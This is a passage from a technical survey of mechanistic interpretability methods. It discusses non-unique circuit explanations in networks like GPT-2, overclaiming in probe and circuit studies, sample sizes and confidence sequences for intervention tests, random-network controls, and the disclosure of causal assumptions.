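The second explanation uses the same neurons as the first but swaps true and false for the intermediate values. The totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations. Merging such pairs doesn't remove the ambiguity, though, because either of two neurons can hold the value of P ∨ Q.

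When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the count had to exclude the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

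Nobody can count every circuit in a large network, so Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which were small. Those layers had 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers have even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Many circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for sets of connections that can do the indirect-object task with every other connection zeroed. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet the model gave the right name every time with either set. Over 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set, but only 11 appeared in every set.

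The researchers explain this by arguing that if connections contribute roughly additively to the output, a large network has so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. The researchers also argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are active during normal operation.

Their smallest circuit suggests that not every such set shows how the model normally works. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP, then to head L10H7, and then to the output, and it gives the right name 86.7% of the time. L10H7 is one of the negative name movers described earlier, and in the intact model it lowers the score of the correct name. When the other connections are set to zero, the head may succeed by suppressing every name in the sentence once and the repeated name twice. If so, the circuit uses a method that the intact model does not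 rely on.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used a question whose answer is "Scar", but which requires a model to first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking only for the main character, which made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and found that replacing as few as four was enough to produce this preference in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

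For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Among the questions where the full group worked, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. It was much more common when the model weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13). This pattern is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data. But it is plausible, since many different small changes can alter an uncertain answer.

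Two different circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the task's tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common tokens. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

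Makou and colleagues conclude that each search returns one of many interchangeable circuits. When they trained small models to follow two different rules, their tests detected the difference. In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. To tell whether two circuits work differently, a researcher therefore has to run each one on the inputs used to find the other, because comparing their diagrams is not enough.

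### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why explanations may not be unique. Underspecification means too many explanations fit the data. Overdetermination means the network has several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behavior.

Underspecification is typical of probes. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 100 labeled prompts, using activations with 1,000 entries. Because the probe has far more weights than labels to match, infinitely many probes will usually classify every prompt correctly, and they will disagree about new prompts. The researcher can narrow the choice by allowing only probes that read a single neuron, and perhaps only one neuron will fit. But this assumes that the network stores the concept in one neuron, and the answer will be wrong if it doesn't.

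Even more explanations fit when the only evidence is a network's behavior. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks, all 100% accurate at determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In the study, a network's circuit is the smallest set of units for which interchange interventions succeeded more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

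The OR network is overdetermined. Testing more values of X would not help, because A and B are equal in every ordinary run. Narrowing the class of explanations can make things worse, since the rule "choose the smallest circuit" excludes {A, B}, the only circuit that passes every test in the table. The researcher needs interventions that change A and B separately.

Requiring an explanation to reproduce more of the model's output also narrowed the range of possible explanations in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues ran the same search method with two goals. When a circuit only had to predict the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%.

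In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, and some pathways may matter only in certain contexts. Richer interventions can't make up for a class of explanations that is too broad, as the non-linear representation dilemma shows. Many studies will need both richer interventions and a narrower class of explanations.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

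In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often claim more than their experiments support. They say the evidence sometimes comes from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy than the claim, and sometimes comes from the right level but doesn't rule out other explanations.

Both problems can arise in the refusal example. Activations that predict refusal may not be where the model computes it. Even if overwriting them changes the refusal rate, they may not be the only refusal mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). If the model refuses whenever either of two pathways detects harm, forcing either one on would produce refusals, so two research teams could each find a different pathway and conclude that it was the only mechanism.

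The table gives Joshi and colleagues' assessment of common methods.

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports | Level of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | The model represents the concept and uses it | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's unique set of concepts | A few features at a time are enough to reconstruct the activations well | Association |
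| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active in new text | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This is the circuit for the behavior | Removing the circuit changes the behavior on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Steering | The model has an internal variable for the concept | Adding the vector changes the behavior | Intervention |

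Yavuz gives an example of a convincing overclaim. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on the neurons' usual signal, but the experiment gives no evidence that this signal carries information about a particular city, so saying that the neurons store knowledge about capitals would be an overclaim.

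In the survey of 186 claims described earlier, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, or 47% excluding cases that depend only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers. Language models classified the claims, with some human checks. When seven models classified the same claims under the same rules, their estimates of the overstated share ranged from 34% to 66%.

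The survey also conflicts with the paper's checklist for authors, because the survey classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim while the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The argument about what each method can support does not depend on the survey's counts.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

A pragmatist can reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

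The reply works for mechanics because the two formulations give the same predictions for every experiment. Explanations of a network may give the same predictions only for the experiments that somebody has run. Suppose Y = 1 in the OR network means that a model refuses, and A and B both detect harmful requests. A new jailbreak prevents A from detecting harm but does not affect B. Circuit {A} predicts that the model will comply, but the model refuses. If another jailbreak blocks B instead, circuit {B} gives the wrong prediction.

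Attempts to control the model can fail in the same way. A developer who believes the circuit is {A} might switch off A to stop unnecessary refusals and find that the model refuses just as often because of B. Both circuits predicted the output perfectly on the original prompts, so those results could not have revealed these failures.

Empirical findings often fail to hold on new inputs. In Yavuz's study, the neurons chosen for one question had similar effects on rephrasings of it but much weaker effects on other questions. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. Non-uniqueness may not have caused these failures, since even a uniquely correct explanation of a narrow behavior could fail on other inputs.

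The pragmatist can also propose testing explanations directly on new inputs. This works when the inputs are available, but the jailbreaks that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of yet. Keeping the whole class of explanations helps the researcher decide what to test. The three circuits for the OR network make the same prediction whenever A and B are equal and disagree whenever A and B differ. The researcher should therefore look for prompts on which A and B differ, and can be more confident in predictions on which all three circuits agree.

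*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the two positions. It accepts that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but holds that there is a fact about which explanations fit best once someone has fixed the queries, the candidate explanations and the measure of error. If several fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

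In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose asking whether two networks work the same way without first deciding how they work. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares classes of networks, so it doesn't require choosing one true interpretation.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so their method uses a sample:

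1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. These changes should not affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether the first network is more similar to its own variant than to the second network, then do the same check for the second network. Repeat this n times and let s be the number of times that a network was more similar to its own variant.

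The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks work in the same way, each check should be like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If each network is always more similar to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method also detected degrees of similarity.

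They then applied it to the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one work the same way, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

The language-model result may instead reflect the training data and general design that models in the same family share, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. This is less of a concern for the list task, where the transformers for each algorithm had different architectures. The method doesn't require choosing an interpretation, but it does need a circuit for each language model to determine which components it can safely alter, and that circuit may not be unique.

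## Estimating and reporting interventional results

Even when an effect is identifiable, researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose a proposed algorithm gives the same output as a network after 190 of 200 swaps, or 95%. The rate of agreement over all possible swaps might be 92% or 97%.

Asiaee writes any such score as an average:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], where X comes from D and I comes from Π

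X is an input drawn from the distribution D, and I is an intervention drawn from the distribution Π. Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1, such as whether the two outputs agree. The estimand θ has no definite value until the researcher specifies both distributions.

### Changing the inputs or the interventions

Asiaee trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and built simpler versions that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test was an interchange intervention that swapped some of the retained units' activations between two images. One simpler network, which kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A reader who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how often the two networks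 agree under heavy swapping.

Changing the inputs can matter just as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. A circuit found using prompts that ask about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on other prompts of that kind, but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

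The comparisons covered 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. The bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on random redraws of the same data, was used to allow for sampling noise. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither.

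Averaging over a broader set of inputs can hide differences in the mechanisms a model uses for them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on an equal mixture of addition and box prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A high score on a mixed dataset is therefore poor evidence that the model uses one mechanism for everything in it.

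### How many runs are enough

Once the distributions are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error. If the n tests are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the number of runs n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), which rounds up to 738. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

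This guarantee holds only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Researchers often check the results after 100 runs, check again after 500, and stop when the score seems good enough. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, so the chance of at least one miss is greater than 5%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value. The simplest kind divides the permitted error probability δ among the runs, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at run n. With δ = 0.05, that is 3.04% at the first run, 0.76% at the second and 0.34% at the third, and the total never exceeds 5%. The researcher can stop at any time, but needs 4,172 runs instead of 738 to reach the same margin of 0.05.

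A betting method usually needs far fewer. For each candidate value m, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the true average is not m:

K_n(m) = Π_t [1 + λ_t(Y_t − m)]

Here Π_t means the product over all runs so far, and λ_t is the size and direction of the bet. Let Y_t be 1 if the explanation and the network disagree and 0 if they agree, and suppose the gambler is betting against m = 0.1, the claim that they disagree 10% of the time. If λ_t is always −½, the gambler's capital grows by 5% after each agreement and shrinks by 45% after each disagreement. If the claim is true, this bet is fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method therefore rejects any value of m for which the capital reaches $20, however many runs that takes.

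If every test ends in agreement, this gambler reaches $20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's program starts without a bet and adjusts λ as it goes. The program needed 64 tests to show that a perfect copy agreed with the network at least 90% of the time, while the simpler sequence needed 889.

Betting's advantage is largest when the scores vary little. For the 256-unit network with 10% swaps, betting needed 64 runs to establish at least 90% agreement, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141. With 50% swaps, none of the networks with units removed reached 90% agreement, but betting could still show that one method of simplification beat random removal. The difference was 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6 points under betting and 6.7 under the simpler sequence.

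Asiaee also tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by copying the heads' clean activations into corrupted runs. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 across the circuits. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 without it. With betting, Asiaee could certify that all five circuits recover at least 95%, so the certificate does not help in choosing among them.

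The narrow margins also apply only to denoising, and a precise estimate of that effect is little help in predicting the effect of a knockout. Restoring the three name movers that make up the smallest circuit recovers about 96% of the behavior, but knocking them out lowers the logit difference by only 5%, as described earlier.

These intervals also require bounded scores, so Asiaee clips recovery scores to the range from 0 to 1. If a patch recovers 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest, the ordinary average is 1, but the clipped average is 0.75.

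### Aiming tests at suspected failures

When a researcher finds a few failures and then chooses tests to find more like them, the score from those tests no longer estimates the original average.

Suppose 10% of the swaps in Π are hard, and an explanation fails on half of those and on none of the others. Its true failure rate is 5%. The researcher draws half the tests from Π and makes the other half hard swaps, so 55% of all tests are hard and the observed failure rate is 27.5%. Weighting each test by

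w = (its probability under Π) / (its probability under the sampling actually used)

corrects this. A hard swap gets a weight of 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and 27.5% × 0.18 is 5% again. Drawing a fixed share of the tests from Π keeps the weights from becoming very large. In this example, no weight can exceed 2.

In Asiaee's experiments, sampling aimed at units involved in earlier failures took more tests than ordinary sampling. Showing that a poor explanation agreed with the digit network less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with aimed sampling. Showing that a better explanation agreed at least 90% of the time took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with aimed sampling. The reason to use aimed sampling is to collect failures worth studying, and the weights keep those failures from distorting the overall agreement estimate.

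### Dead salmon and random networks

Researchers who test many components and report the best one need a further correction. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a margin of 0.05 that holds for all heads at once requires 1,732 runs per head, instead of the 738 needed for a single head.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed that running many tests without correction can produce false positives. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The scan covered 8,064 voxels, or small blocks of the scanned space. At a significance level of 0.001, about 8 voxels should appear to respond by chance, and 16 did. After correction for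 the number of tests, none did, even at a level of 0.25.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaces all the weights in BERT, an early language model, with random numbers, so the network could not have learned anything about sentiment. Across 300 sentences from movie reviews, some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at a significance level of 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these weak correlations.

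A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correction is the wrong remedy because the result need not be a fluke. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Accuracy above 50% is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognize sentiment.

A better comparison is with random networks. The researcher applies the whole method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, then computes

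p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

In a larger test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

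The choice of control determines what the comparison measures. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the word embeddings (the token vectors before any layer has processed them) explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places. With these embeddings kept and the later layers randomized, a probe on the last layer explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that. Comparing the trained model with this control measures what the later layers learned, whereas comparing it with a fully randomized model would also count what the embeddings learned.

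*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares circuits with random circuits from the same network. If the researcher found the circuit by searching, the control should also include a search, since the best of many random circuits will look better than a typical one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by repeating its entire selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable. Beating such a control does not show that a circuit is minimal or unique (see the previous section on non-uniqueness).

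### How much circuits change between searches

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuit searches are. They first computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects from gradients, a common shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

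They then repeated whole searches on three models and three tasks, measuring the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Average overlap was 0.56 between bootstrap redraws of the prompts, about the score of two 100-connection circuits that share 72 connections. It was 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts did, perhaps partly because a redraw repeats some prompts and omits over a third of them, so it contains less information.

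Changing the search settings had larger effects. On a task about completing years, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a Llama model, with three in common. Both circuits gave the model's answer on about 80% of prompts. On the indirect-object task, two circuits of nine and six connections shared one, an overlap of 0.07. But those circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, so their low overlap mostly shows that the searches failed.

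Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8. Their own average was 0.56.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of this instability comes from the search method. The gradient method they studied averages a connection's gradients equally over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. When they instead weighted each gradient by how much the activation changed at that step, overlap between datasets was as high or higher.

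Better scoring did not remove the differences between sentence templates. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to subjects, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by template, and the groups barely overlapped. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases seems more encouraging, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

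Wu and colleagues are less worried about circuits that get very poor faithfulness scores on a few prompts. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which can be almost zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 21 instead of 1, although the two effects differ by only 0.20. Reporting the difference as well would make it clear that the gap is small.

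*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes the search more stable by running it on many random subsamples of the dataset. It certifies a component as in or out of the circuit only if a limited number of changes to the dataset could not reverse that decision, and otherwise abstains. This protects against an unlucky choice of examples, but it would still certify a mistake that the search makes on every subsample.

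### Stating the assumptions

None of these statistics tests the assumptions needed to infer a mechanism from a measured effect. Lin and Liu audited how often interpretability papers state those assumptions. They chose ten papers from four research areas, and one person rated each. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them partially, and four did not state them at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions, and three did so in part.

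Two people then independently rated 30 papers. Again, neither found a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the raters' disagreements were resolved. The raters often disagreed. They gave the same rating on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, compared with about 42% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

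The larger audit has a more serious weakness because its raters saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu call the absence of dedicated sections their robust finding, but raters can't tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section. The evidence for that finding therefore comes from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately and do not present as a representative sample.

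The case for disclosing assumptions does not depend on these counts. Economists still argue about causes, but they expect a paper to state the assumptions behind a causal claim so that others can challenge them. Lin and Liu propose five disclosure rules. The table expands on one of their examples by applying the rules to the claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads performs the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

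| Rule | Application to the circuit |
| --- | --- |
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal | These heads cause GPT-2 small to name the indirect object in sentences of the tested forms |
| Name the identification strategy | Path patching, with corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names |
| List the assumptions in their own section, with reasons and evidence | The circuit includes every pathway for the task; patching activates no dormant pathway; the logit difference captures the behavior |
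| For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it | For the first assumption, remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compare the two |
| Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails | If the circuit is incomplete, its heads contribute to the task, but other heads may also perform it |

Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that authors might fill such a section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from checklists. They also answer the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, by exempting papers that make no causal claims.

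Their audit records no falsification test in the original paper on this circuit. That seems too harsh, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran the completeness test described earlier and found cases where the circuit and the whole model behaved very differently. Under the fifth rule, they would have had to explain how this result affects the claim that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism.
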